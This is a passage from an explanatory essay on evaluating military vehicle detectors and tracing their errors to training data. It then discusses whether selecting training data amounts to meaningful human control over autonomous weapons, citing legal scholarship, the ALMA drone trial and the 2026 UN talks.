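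The drop is steep for an extra 500 metres. A vehicle at 3.0 kilometres looks only 17% narrower than at 2.5, and YOLOatr's training already included copies rescaled by up to 30%, so size alone probably doesn't explain the drop. Safdar and colleagues suggest that the surrounding clutter also changes with distance and that the targets lose detail. The detectors may also have learned the patches of desert behind the vehicles, which would be a shortcut feature.

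The score at 3.0 kilometres isn't very precise either, because it comes from two videos of each vehicle. The difference between the T-72 (62.2%) and the pickup (16.3%) may partly reflect what happened to be in those videos. The team thinks the tank was easier because it's larger and gives off more heat.

Engineers can avoid the first problem by assigning whole videos, and preferably whole locations and days, to either training or testing.

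### Looking for weak groups

A system can score well on average and still do badly on one group of images, as the Waterbirds tests showed. The simplest check is to record the weather, time of day, distance, place and vehicle type for each test image, then calculate a score for each group.

The number of groups to test grows quickly as conditions are added. Four kinds of weather, two times of day, five distances, four backgrounds and ten vehicle types make 1,600 combinations. Checking that the error rate is no more than 1% in each would take at least 480,000 independent images, so testers have to decide which combinations matter most.

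Small groups of test images can also suggest weaknesses that don't exist. If a classifier is right 90% of the time under all conditions and testers score it on 20 groups of 50 images, the worst group will typically score about 82% by chance. Testers who find such a group should collect new images of the same kind and test again before concluding that the classifier has a weakness.

Another difficulty is that groups usually differ in more than one way, as the STORE footage from France and Norway did. Testers can avoid this by changing only one thing in each image. If they add artificial snow to 1,000 pictures, and 100 correct answers become wrong while 20 wrong ones become correct, the snow must have caused the net loss of eight percentage points. They can also test for a shortcut by pasting a cut-out tank onto different backgrounds. If the classifier is using the tank, its answers should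 hardly change.

The method's weakness is that the changes are artificial. A pasted tank, for example, may have visible edges that affect the result. Testers also have to think of each change in advance, as they do with each group.

### Using vision-language models to describe errors

Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, tested a way to find weak groups that nobody has listed. A vision-language model turns each picture into a list of numbers, with similar lists for pictures with similar content. The software then subtracts the average list for a class from the list of each test picture in that class, which in principle removes most of what describes the object and leaves what describes its surroundings. It sorts the pictures into clusters, and a second model, GPT-5 mini, uses up to five words or phrases to describe what ten pictures from each cluster have in common.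 Testers can then compare the classifier's accuracy across the clusters.

The team first tried this on 8,040 web pictures of 93 dog breeds, using a classifier that was right on 90% of the 887 test pictures. The software found nine clusters, including puppies, dogs in snow and dogs lying on furniture. The classifier's accuracy was lowest, at 71%, on a cluster with cluttered backgrounds and blurred or low-resolution images.

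That cluster has only 14 pictures, so 71% accuracy means four mistakes. A classifier that was equally good everywhere would make four or more mistakes in 14 pictures about 4% of the time, and with nine clusters there were nine chances for this to happen. The result is a reason to collect more blurred pictures, but little more. The software also did not assign 53% of the pictures to any cluster. Judging by the reported accuracies, about half of the classifier's mistakes were in those pictures, so the method did not explain them.

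The software did better when the team created the problem deliberately. They altered every test picture with artificial snow, rain, motion blur, bars or a blacked-out strip, which reduced the classifier's accuracy to 38%. The software now put every picture into one of three clusters, which closely matched the types of alteration. One had the snow and rain, another had most of the bars, and the third had the blur and the strips. Most of the descriptions were accurate, such as "vertical occlusion" for the bars, but the third cluster's description included "indoor", which wasn't true of many of its pictures.

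The military pictures, 289 images of vehicles from three public videos from Ukraine, were harder. The clusters mostly grouped pictures by source video. Accuracy was 44% on one cluster, which came almost entirely from a low-quality video. This was the most important weakness in the set, but GPT-5 mini described the cluster as "silhouette, color, angle, background, lighting" and did not mention the poor image quality. A simple table of accuracy by video would have located the problem just as well.

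When Alblas and colleagues combined these pictures with photographs of 18 types of military vehicle and footage from the STORE project, they got 22 clusters from 2,197 pictures. Most clusters contained pictures from only one of the three collections, and many descriptions repeated the same terms, such as "low resolution" and "occluded". The team suspects that the model's own training data included few military vehicles, and that the vehicles' surroundings varied too little for the subtraction to work.

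The military test may also have missed some kinds of error, because the team sorted the Ukrainian pictures with the same model it was testing as a classifier. If the model can't detect a feature that sets some pictures apart, it may misclassify those pictures and also fail to group them together. The team concludes that such methods can't yet replace human testers but may help them decide where to look.

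### Tracing a mistake back to the training examples

Once testers find a mistake, the designer will want to know which training examples caused it. Research on this question is called data attribution. The direct method is to remove one example, retrain the model and see whether its answer changes, but doing this for each of 100,000 examples would take 100,000 training runs.

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a shortcut from statistics. If we remove example z from n training examples, the loss on a test image changes by approximately

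(1/n) · g(test) · H⁻¹ · g(z)

Here g(z) is the gradient of the loss on the removed example, a list of how fast that loss rises as each weight increases. It measures how strongly the example pulls on the weights. H, the Hessian, is a table of second derivatives of the average training loss, and measures how strongly the training data as a whole resist changes to the weights. Multiplying g(z) by the inverse, H⁻¹, gives the change in the weights when the example is removed. Multiplying that by g(test) gives the resulting change in the loss on the test image. If the result is positive, removing the example increases the loss, so the example was helping.

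We can do this by hand for a model with one weight. Suppose the weight estimates the length of a truck in metres, and the loss is half the squared error. Ten training examples average 7 metres, so training gives a weight of 7. One of them is an 11-metre bus mislabelled as a truck. Its gradient is 7 − 11 = −4, and H is 1, so the formula predicts that removing the bus will change the weight by −4/10 = −0.40. The other nine examples average 6.56 metres, so the actual change is −0.44. For a 6-metre test truck, the gradient is 7 − 6 = 1, so the formula predicts that the loss will fall by 0.40. It actually falls by 0.35.

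The formula assumes that training has reached the lowest possible loss, that the loss is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, and that removing one example changes little. Deep networks normally violate the first two assumptions. H also has 100 trillion entries for a network of ten million weights. Koh and Liang avoided writing it out by calculating only its effect on particular lists of numbers. When the loss was not bowl-shaped, they added a constant to H's diagonal (damping). Their predictions closely matched retraining for a simple model of handwritten digits. For a network of 2,616 weights that had not finished training, the correlation with retraining was 0.86.

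Larger networks gave worse results. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) splits the disagreement between the formula and actual retraining into five parts, of which three mattered most. The first is that a network retrained from scratch may settle on quite different weights. The second is that damping keeps the predicted weights close to the old ones. The third is that if the original training stopped early, retraining also changes the network by training it for longer. The other two parts, the straight-line approximation and errors in calculating H⁻¹, were much smaller. Bae and colleagues conclude that the formula is fairly good at estimating how the existing model would change if it had to forget one example while keeping its other predictions much the same, which can still be useful for finding wrong labels.

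### How accurate the newer methods are

Researchers usually score these methods by choosing many random groups of training examples, retraining the model without each one, and comparing the actual losses with the predicted ones. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) describes this measure, called the linear datamodeling score. It is a rank correlation, so 1 means the method put the groups in exactly the right order and 0 means its order was no better than chance.

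*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) greatly raised the score for image classifiers. The method fixes every random choice in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the images. It then works backwards through the whole training run to calculate exactly how the final loss depends on each example, without assuming that training has reached a minimum. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, repeated the test on more models and looked for a version that needed less computation. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, applied MAGIC to small language models that were learning arithmetic.

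| Study | Model and method | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and Engstrom | Image classifier, older methods, 1% of examples removed | 0.25 |
| Ilyas and Engstrom | The same, MAGIC | 0.96 |
| Chen and colleagues | Image classifier, MAGIC, 1% removed | 0.91 |
| Chen and colleagues | The same, 5% removed | 0.78 |
| Chen and colleagues | Cheaper method with a tenth of the runs, 1% removed | 0.34 |
| Lee and colleagues | Language model, MAGIC, whole training run | 0.17–0.22 |
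| Lee and colleagues | Larger language model, MAGIC, 100 steps of training | 0.86–0.99 |

MAGIC's main drawback is that each test image needs its own backward pass, which takes three to five times as long as training the model. That is practical for one serious mistake but not for 10,000 routine ones. The faster method measures mixtures of test images, so that 50 passes can cover 500 images, but it loses most of the accuracy.

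Long training runs can also make the numbers in MAGIC's calculation too large for the computer to represent. In the language models, the quantity that MAGIC carries backwards grew by at least 0.4% per step, which multiplies it by about 10⁵³ over 30,518 steps, and nearly half of the results overflowed. Limiting the growth prevented the overflow but didn't make the predictions accurate.

Lee and colleagues also found that a ranking of individual pieces of training data held only for the run that produced it. When they changed the random seed or another training setting, the correlation between the old and new rankings was at most 0.09. This matters to a designer, because a corrected dataset will normally go into a new run. Patterns across whole types of data were much more stable. One type, worked examples, contained a large share of both the most helpful and the most harmful pieces. When the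 team removed all the worked examples, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 when the team removed the same amount of data at random. (The worked examples had the same format as the test problems, which probably explains part of this.)

A high influence score also doesn't mean an example shows what the designer expects. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained pairs of language models, one on all the text and one on the text without sentences showing a particular grammatical pattern or fact. For questions that only the first model got right, they checked whether attribution methods traced the answers to the removed sentences. For one pattern, up to 86% of the ten top-ranked sentences were of the right kind. For sentences with words like "himself", the figure was 30%, while a keyword search scored 100%. For facts it was at most 35%,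 and many of the other sentences mentioned only one of the fact's two names, such as Paris without France. The method that ignored H did worst overall.

*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) avoids using H by averaging over many plausible sets of weights instead. None of these studies tested a detector on military video, so it's unclear how well any of the methods would work there.

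### What a designer can do with the answer

Attribution can help find wrong labels. Koh and Liang reversed 10% of the labels in a collection of emails marked as spam or not spam, then ranked the emails by how much each one affected the model's answer on that same email. Checking the emails in this order repaired the data faster than checking them at random or starting with those with the highest loss. A military team could use such a ranking to decide which of 150,000 boxes an expert should check first.

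Tracing a mistake back to the training examples can also reveal that a decision rests on very few of them. Koh and Liang trained a model on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital. They removed most of the children from the data, leaving four, three of whom had returned, and the model then made many mistakes about children. The cause was not obvious from the model's weights, since 14 of the 127 features had larger weights than the one for being a child. But when they traced one of the mistakes, those four children were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient. A designer who traced a camera's mistake about ambulances at night, for example, to four such pictures would know to collect more.

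If the influential pictures share a background instead, the designer can add pictures in which the object and that background don't appear together. However, the most influential pictures don't always look relevant. In a test with dogs and fish, some of the pictures that most helped a network recognise a fish were of dogs.

The same mathematics can estimate the effect of adding an example, as *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes for robots. A team with 50,000 new labelled frames could use it to pick the most useful 5,000. But it only works on frames that already exist. If a detector misses tanks in snow because its training set had none, attribution will rank the sunny pictures in that set, and someone still has to notice that none of them shows snow. A designer also cannot trace a mistake to the pictures used to pretrain a downloaded model without having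 those pictures.

After any of these repairs, the designer needs new test images. Suppose a detector fails on 50 test images, and the designer traces the failures, fixes the labels and adds similar pictures until the detector gets all 50 right. The designer has now used those images to choose the training data, so a perfect score on them is no longer evidence of how the detector will perform on images it hasn't seen.

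## Whether choosing training data counts as human control over force

Tests can measure how often a detector gives the label its designers wanted, but they can't establish whether that label is a good enough reason to kill somebody. Lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether the people who chose the training examples control the killing when a weapon acts on the label by itself. This is partly because "control" has no agreed meaning and partly because the answer depends on the target.

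### Visual labels and legal categories

The law of war requires an attacker to distinguish fighters from civilians and military objectives from other objects. Some of these distinctions are visible, but many depend on what people are doing and what they intend.

Civilians are protected from attack except while they take a direct part in the fighting. Soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight are also protected. Under the 1977 Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, an object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

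| Visual label | What an attacker has to find out | What the image may not show |
|---|---|---|
| Tank | Whether destroying it offers an advantage now | The crew abandoned it a week ago |
| Person with a rifle | Whether this is a fighter, or a civilian taking part in the fighting | The rifle is for guarding cattle |
| Person lying still | Whether the person is out of the fight | A wound on the side facing the ground |
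| School | Whether soldiers are using it | Anything indoors |

The label "tank" comes close to a legal category because a working enemy tank is nearly always a military objective, but even careful labelling won't make "person with a rifle" come close to one.

The law relies on some visible signs, such as uniforms, white flags and the red cross. A designer can collect pictures of these signs and make them separate classes, which would be well worth doing. A white flag is a good reason not to shoot, but the lack of one doesn't justify shooting. A hospital is still protected without a red cross on its roof, and so is a soldier who is unconscious and can't wave a flag.

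Attacking a lawful target is still unlawful if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. For example, attacking a tank parked beside an occupied house might be justified if the tank is holding up a whole brigade, but not if it has run out of fuel. The images could be identical in both cases, so no label given to the tank in the training data could determine whether an attack would be lawful.

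### Target profiles and the proxy problem

A target profile is the set of sensor readings that makes a weapon apply force. For an anti-vehicle mine, it is a certain weight on a plate. The mine's designers used weight as a proxy for tanks, but a loaded bus can be heavy enough to set it off too. In a weapon with a learned classifier, the profile is every image that scores high enough for a target class.

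The classifier therefore adds a second source of error to the one that any proxy has. Roughly,

share of alarms that are lawful targets = share of alarms with the right label × share of objects with that label that are lawful targets

Suppose 99% of a detector's alarms for "person with a rifle" are correct, in a region where 70% of people with rifles are fighters. Then about 69% of the alarms are for lawful targets. A perfect detector would raise this only to 70%. If the label is "tank" and 98% of tanks are lawful targets, the same 99% gives about 97%, and better training data could raise that slightly, to at most 98%. These figures ignore mislabelled objects that happen to be lawful targets.

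Miller (2025), a philosopher, thinks the difficulty is more fundamental because software cannot recognise innocence or any other moral property. In Miller's view, it can only follow "non-moral proxies", such as a rule to shoot only at two-legged figures that carry weapons, wear a certain shade of uniform and have nobody nearby. Miller doubts that anyone will find a reliable statistical link between such proxies and the moral properties they stand for.

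That seems too pessimistic about tanks in open country, far from any town, but it is much more convincing about people, because a soldier who has just decided to surrender may look exactly as he did a second earlier. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) reports that the ICRC makes a similar distinction. It wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and for autonomous weapons generally it wants effective supervision, with the ability to intervene and switch the weapon off.

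### The case for counting data as control

Someone who accepts all this can still argue that prior control is enough for suitable targets. The argument has four premises:

1. People control a use of force if the outcome follows their reasons and they can foresee it.
2. Choosing the training examples makes the classifier's outputs depend on the designers' reasons.
3. Designers can foresee those outputs in the conditions they have tested.
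4. Commanders can know what those conditions are and keep the weapon within them.

If all of these are true, the designers and commanders control the force between them, although nobody looks at the individual targets.

The idea of control used here comes from Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven's *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), which sets two conditions. The first, *tracking*, requires the whole system, including the people and organisations around the machine, to respond to the relevant facts and to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation. The second, *tracing*, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

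Neither condition requires a person to operate the weapon directly. A guard who presses "approve" whenever a light comes on, without knowing what turns it on, fails both conditions, because the guard isn't responding to anything about the target and doesn't understand the system. A weapon that nobody is watching could in principle come closer to meeting them. The account therefore suits defenders of prior control, but it sets a high standard, because the system must track all the relevant moral reasons, including those that nobody thought to turn into a label.

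### Foreseeing an attack without being able to stop it

Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini would reject the definition of control in the first premise because it leaves out the operator. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Meaningful Human Control* (2020), they argue that the operator must stop malfunctions from turning into attacks on civilians, be someone who can answer for an attack, and ensure that a moral agent makes the decision to kill. An engineer who chose the training pictures two years earlier can't notice a malfunction when the weapon is used.

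Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't a military one, or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. Someone has to be watching to notice either problem.

The usual reply is that a gunner can't call back a shell either, yet we still consider gunners to have control over artillery. I think this reply works only when the delay between the human's choice and the use of force is short.

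 Suppose civilians enter a target area at random moments, once every ten hours on average. The chance that at least one has arrived t hours after the last human decision is 1 − e^(−t/10):

| Time since the last human decision | Chance that a civilian has arrived |
|---|---|
| 30 seconds (a shell in flight) | 0.08% |
| 5 minutes | 0.8% |
| 1 hour | 9.5% |
| 8 hours | 55% |

A drone that searches for eight hours is acting on a decision about a place that has probably changed since. Amoroso and Tamburrini want a person to decide on each target by default, but would accept looser supervision of some defensive systems, such as those that shoot down incoming rockets.

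### Whether the outputs follow the designers' reasons

Shortcut features are a problem for the premise about designers' reasons. The two-number tank detector's outputs depended on its training examples, and on the designers' reasons only to the extent that those reasons had affected the choice of examples.

Joshua Hughes, a lawyer, takes this argument further in a 2018 chapter on deep learning and automatic target recognition. He argues that the resulting software does not understand context and that people can hardly follow how it reaches an answer, so it may seem to work as intended when it doesn't. He accepts that using it could be lawful in very narrow circumstances, but concludes that fully autonomous weapons should not use deep learning to recognise targets unless the software can deal with context and people can understand it.

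A defender can answer that testers can find out whether an output tracks a reason without reading the weights, by changing the reason and seeing whether the output changes. If the label stays the same on a new background but changes when a tractor replaces the tank, the detector is responding to something about the tank. The defender can add that soldiers can't explain how they recognise a tank either.

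This is a good answer to the complaint about opacity but a weaker one to the complaint about context. A soldier who has recognised a tank can still notice the crew climbing out with their hands up, even if training never covered this. A detector with no label for surrender will correctly keep reporting a tank but won't report the surrender.

Yasmin Afina, who has worked on military AI at UNIDIR, treats the handling of data as part of how a state complies with the law or fails to. On this view, leaving ambulances out of a training set is a legal matter as well as a technical oversight, because an attacker has a legal duty to take precautions, and choosing the data is one of the times to take them. Afina's approach makes the premise more modest and more useful, since it implies that choosing data can make outputs depend on legal reasons only if someone who has those reasons helps write the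 class list and tests confirm the result. The published lists for Ukraine's Avengers platform, which include no civilians, would be an obvious first case to examine.

### What kind of foresight testing gives

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that the makers and operators of learning machines can't, in principle, predict what the machines will do, and so can't fairly be held responsible for it. He was mainly concerned with machines that keep learning in use. A classifier that stops learning before it is used is more predictable, since the same pixels will normally produce the same scores. But nobody knows in advance which pixels it will receive, and a held-out test only gives an error rate for images like those in the test.

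Miller answers that control comes in degrees, and that unpredictability reduces it without necessarily removing it. Whether the reduction is morally acceptable depends on how much harm the weapon can do, how far it can travel, how good its sensor data are, whether civilians have left the area, and what the war is about. For example, reduced control is easier to accept in a small drone that flies two kilometres along a trench line that civilians left long ago than in the same drone over a suburb. Miller also thinks that the unpredictability may be low if the weapon can't learn during a mission.

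Artillery officers already work with this kind of foresight, since they know how widely their shells scatter but not where each one will land. The comparison supports counting the choice of training data as human control, but the cases differ in two ways. Shells scatter around a point someone chose, whereas a classifier can make a mistake anywhere the weapon can search. Shells also mostly miss for separate reasons, while a hundred drones with the same model will tend to make the same mistake.

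To see why the second difference matters, suppose each weapon has a 1% chance of hitting the wrong thing. With 100 independent shells, one goes wrong on average, and the chance of five or more is about 0.3%. With 100 drones that meet the same conditions and fail together, the average is also one, but there is a 99% chance of no mistakes and a 1% chance of a hundred. A commander who has seen only the average error rate can't tell these situations apart.

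So the premise about foresight is true of rates in tested conditions, if the test was large and varied enough, but not of individual attacks. Whether foreseeing a rate is enough depends on how bad the worst outcome could be, which is roughly Miller's point.

### Whether commanders can stay within the tested conditions

A commander could receive a sheet listing the conditions in which the detector works: on tracked vehicles, in snow, in daylight, from a height of 50 to 300 metres, and not under nets. The commander can easily see whether there is snow, but may not know whether the enemy has started using new nets. If the sheet lists six conditions and the commander judges each one correctly 95% of the time, independently, all six judgements will be right only about 74% of the time. The sheet also can't list conditions that nobody knew were important, such as the presence of chain-link fences,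 which a pretrained model may have learned to associate with some class. UNIDIR's argument about "known unknowns" applies strongly here.

Ingvild Bode and colleagues at the University of Southern Denmark study human control across a weapon's whole life cycle, from design and training to use. On this view, the people who choose training data exercise some of the control, which partly supports the defender. But Bode's work also gives a reason not to let control during design and training replace control during use. In *Meaning-less human control* (2021), a study of air-defence systems, Bode and Tom Watts argued that decades of added automation had often left operators with too little time and too little understanding of the system to make a meaningful decision. Designers had reduced the operator's role through a series of sensible changes, without anyone deciding to abolish human control.

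Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, makes the most developed proposal for how commanders could do their part in advance. It is modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients write down what doctors should do if they can no longer decide for themselves. In an "advance control directive", commanders would deliberate with experts before an operation, without time pressure, and authorise what autonomous systems may do later.

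The proposal targets three situations in which live supervision works badly. There may be too many systems to follow at once, as in a swarm. Events may happen too fast for people to react, or so slowly that people stop paying attention, as when an unmanned submarine patrols for weeks. Simulation can help with the last two because planners can slow down a fast system until people can go through each decision, and speed up a slow one until it holds their interest.

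Devitt thinks the commanders would have to do more than sign a form. They would have to work with the system during development, exercises and trials until they had good reason to be confident that it could identify legitimate targets. This is a better answer to the problem of the six conditions than a longer sheet would be, because people who have watched a detector fail in fog will be wary of using it in fog. Devitt leaves open whether autonomous systems can be predictable enough, and doesn't set out specific legal limits.

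The medical comparison is weak in two ways. When a situation arises that the patient didn't foresee, a doctor can consider what the patient would have wanted. A classifier can't interpret a directive this way, so the commander doesn't control what it does in situations the directive fails to cover. Patients also accept risks to themselves, while most of the risk from a commander's directive falls on people who never saw it.

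### A trained recogniser and a hand-drawn map

In January 2026, BAE Systems' small drone ALMA flew over a snowy test range in Sweden and detected several objects. It ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped explosives. InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі штучним інтелектом сам обрав ціль* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of an English article, reports that people defined the mission, set the parameters and pressed the button to start. A pilot stood by but never took over. The drone's software came from Scaleout, a Swedish company that also works on federated learning.

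The original article, *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026), adds that the drone relied on a map drawn by a human. If the map marked where the drone could attack, as seems likely, the trial combined two kinds of prior control. The training examples shaped what the drone would report as an engineering vehicle, and the map limited where it could act on that report.

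The map is by far the easier one to check. Anyone can look at it and object that the line runs too close to a village. It also reduces mistakes in a way that doesn't depend on the classifier:

expected number of civilian vehicles mistaken for targets = civilian vehicles per km² × area in km² × share of them that the classifier gets wrong

With two civilian vehicles per square kilometre and an error rate of 1%, a search area of 100 square kilometres contains two vehicles that the drone would mistake for targets. An area of one square kilometre contains 0.02. To get the same improvement from better training data, the designers would have to cut the error rate to 0.01%, and showing that they had done so would take about 30,000 independent trials without a mistake. However, limiting the search area on a map doesn't stop anyone from driving into it after the drone has taken off.

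The trial is weak evidence about control over force in war. It was a single strike on a test range, where there was presumably no civilian traffic to mistake for a target. InternetUA notes that BAE's press release about the event doesn't mention the strike. The article also says that the Israeli Harpy, in service since the 1990s, can find and attack radar transmitters whose location was unknown at launch. The Harpy's target profile is a radar signal, so this kind of autonomy does not require an image classifier.

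Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) describes a trial also held at Karlskoga, at −18°C. It names a different drone and different targets, so this may have been a separate test, and it doesn't mention any limit on the area. The company reports that the drone pursued its target without an operator, but that heavy fog and low contrast made detection harder for the models. It also states that a model which isn't updated "reflects the conditions it was trained on".

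Scaleout's remedy for distribution shift is frequent retraining. According to 24 Канал's *Шведський стартап розробив малу ШІ-модель для автономного розпізнавання й атаки цілей дронами*, another Ukrainian report, a model trained in the desert can be adapted to a city within a day, and the software can also learn during a mission. Retraining helps, but it also makes the argument for prior control harder to defend. If a commander signs a directive on Monday and the model changes on Tuesday, the commander has not approved the model now in use. A directive would at least have to name the model version and lapse when that version changes.

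### Who answers for a mistake

Suppose a drone of this kind attacks a bus covered with a tarpaulin because the classifier labels it an armoured vehicle. Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) considers who could be blamed in such cases. The programmers may have warned that the weapon would sometimes choose wrongly, and the army accepted the risk. The commander's order didn't determine which target the weapon would attack. Punishing the machine makes no sense. Sparrow concludes that nobody can fairly be held responsible. Because a just war requires that someone can answer for the deaths, he argues that it's wrong to use such weapons.

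Sparrow was writing about machines much more independent than a frozen classifier. The makers of a classifier can often learn in advance what kinds of mistakes it makes, which makes it harder for them to say the choice wasn't theirs. Miller denies that there is any gap in moral responsibility. In Miller's view, politicians and commanders who knew of the risk, or should have known, are responsible if they use the weapon anyway, and designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share that responsibility.

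That reply depends heavily on what people "should have known". By Devitt's account, people aren't morally responsible for what they could not have foreseen, which excuses the crowd workers who labelled images for Maven without knowing that the military would use them. An engineer who knew that the training set had no covered buses and kept quiet would not be excused, nor would a commander who read a warning about buses and sent the drone along a bus route. The more common case, in which nobody checked, falls between these. Such cases would be much easier to judge with records of what went into the training set and who decided to leave things out.

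Even with records, some failures would surprise careful people, and then there may be no one to blame, as in some accidents with ordinary machines. Criminal law would hold people responsible in fewer cases still. A conviction for a war crime generally requires intent or knowledge, so a careless choice of pictures could lead to deaths without anyone being guilty of one. The state would still be responsible under international law for violations by its armed forces, which may lead to compensation but won't necessarily make engineers more careful.

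### Weapons reviews and national policy

Article 36 of the 1977 Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether its use would be illegal in some or all circumstances. The article doesn't mention data, but a reviewer can still ask for the class list, the sources of the images and the test results for each kind of terrain, and probably has to, because there is no written target profile. One of the objections to deep learning that Hughes lists is that reviewers can't properly review a system they don't understand.

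Updates make review harder. If developers release a new model every two weeks, fully reviewing each version means 26 reviews a year. If reviewers examine only the first version, the weapon will spend most of its service life running software they haven't reviewed. A workable compromise might be to approve a range of changes in advance and require every new version to pass fixed tests, but those tests would have to catch models that have forgotten earlier training or learned new shortcut features.

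The United States isn't a party to Protocol I but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. Its main policy on autonomy is the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023. Devitt quotes its definition of an autonomous weapon, which includes weapons that an operator can override. The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't specify that they must approve each target. People also exercise judgment when they choose data, test the system or draw a map, so the required judgment could include control exercised in advance.

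Several of the directive's other requirements resemble the premises above. Testing must be realistic and account for enemy countermeasures. The weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, or else stop or request further input. Software changed after operational testing must be tested again. For data, the directive relies on the department's ethical principles for AI, which call for data sources that people can audit. However, these requirements are department policy, which the department can rewrite. The 2023 text also lets the deputy secretary waive the senior review for urgent military need.

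Ukraine's formal rules are stricter and, according to Small Wars Journal, prohibit fully autonomous targeting at the final stage. The journal also reports that the drone-maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy wants to change them and is building a battery of 64 interceptors that needs people only at the last step. 24 Канал reports that Ukrainian forces already use onboard AI in cheap loitering munitions. Both reports can be true if an operator marks the target and the software only steers the drone to it.

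### The UN talks

The UN expert group has paid more attention to limits that a commander can set than to training data. In its 2023 report, the group agreed that states should, when necessary, limit the types of target a system can engage and the duration, area and scale of its operation, and should train the operators. Training data matters indirectly here, because a limit on target types is only as good as the classifier that enforces it. The group's 2019 guiding principles also accept that human–machine interaction can take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life. A state could cite this to support the argument for prior control, but it doesn't establish how much control is enough.

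The conference in November 2026 left these questions open. Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. Løvold (2026) writes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia held up the agenda on the first day and later rejected the word "negotiate" in the final report. The parties settled on a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". JURIST also attributes the outcome to American opposition.

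日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), a Japanese news report, adds that the conference asked the expert group to recommend whether the instrument should be binding. Because the experts work by consensus, a single state can block any sentence in the instrument, including one about training data. In the meantime, the existing law of war applies to autonomous weapons as to all others, and each state decides what its reviewers should ask about the training images.
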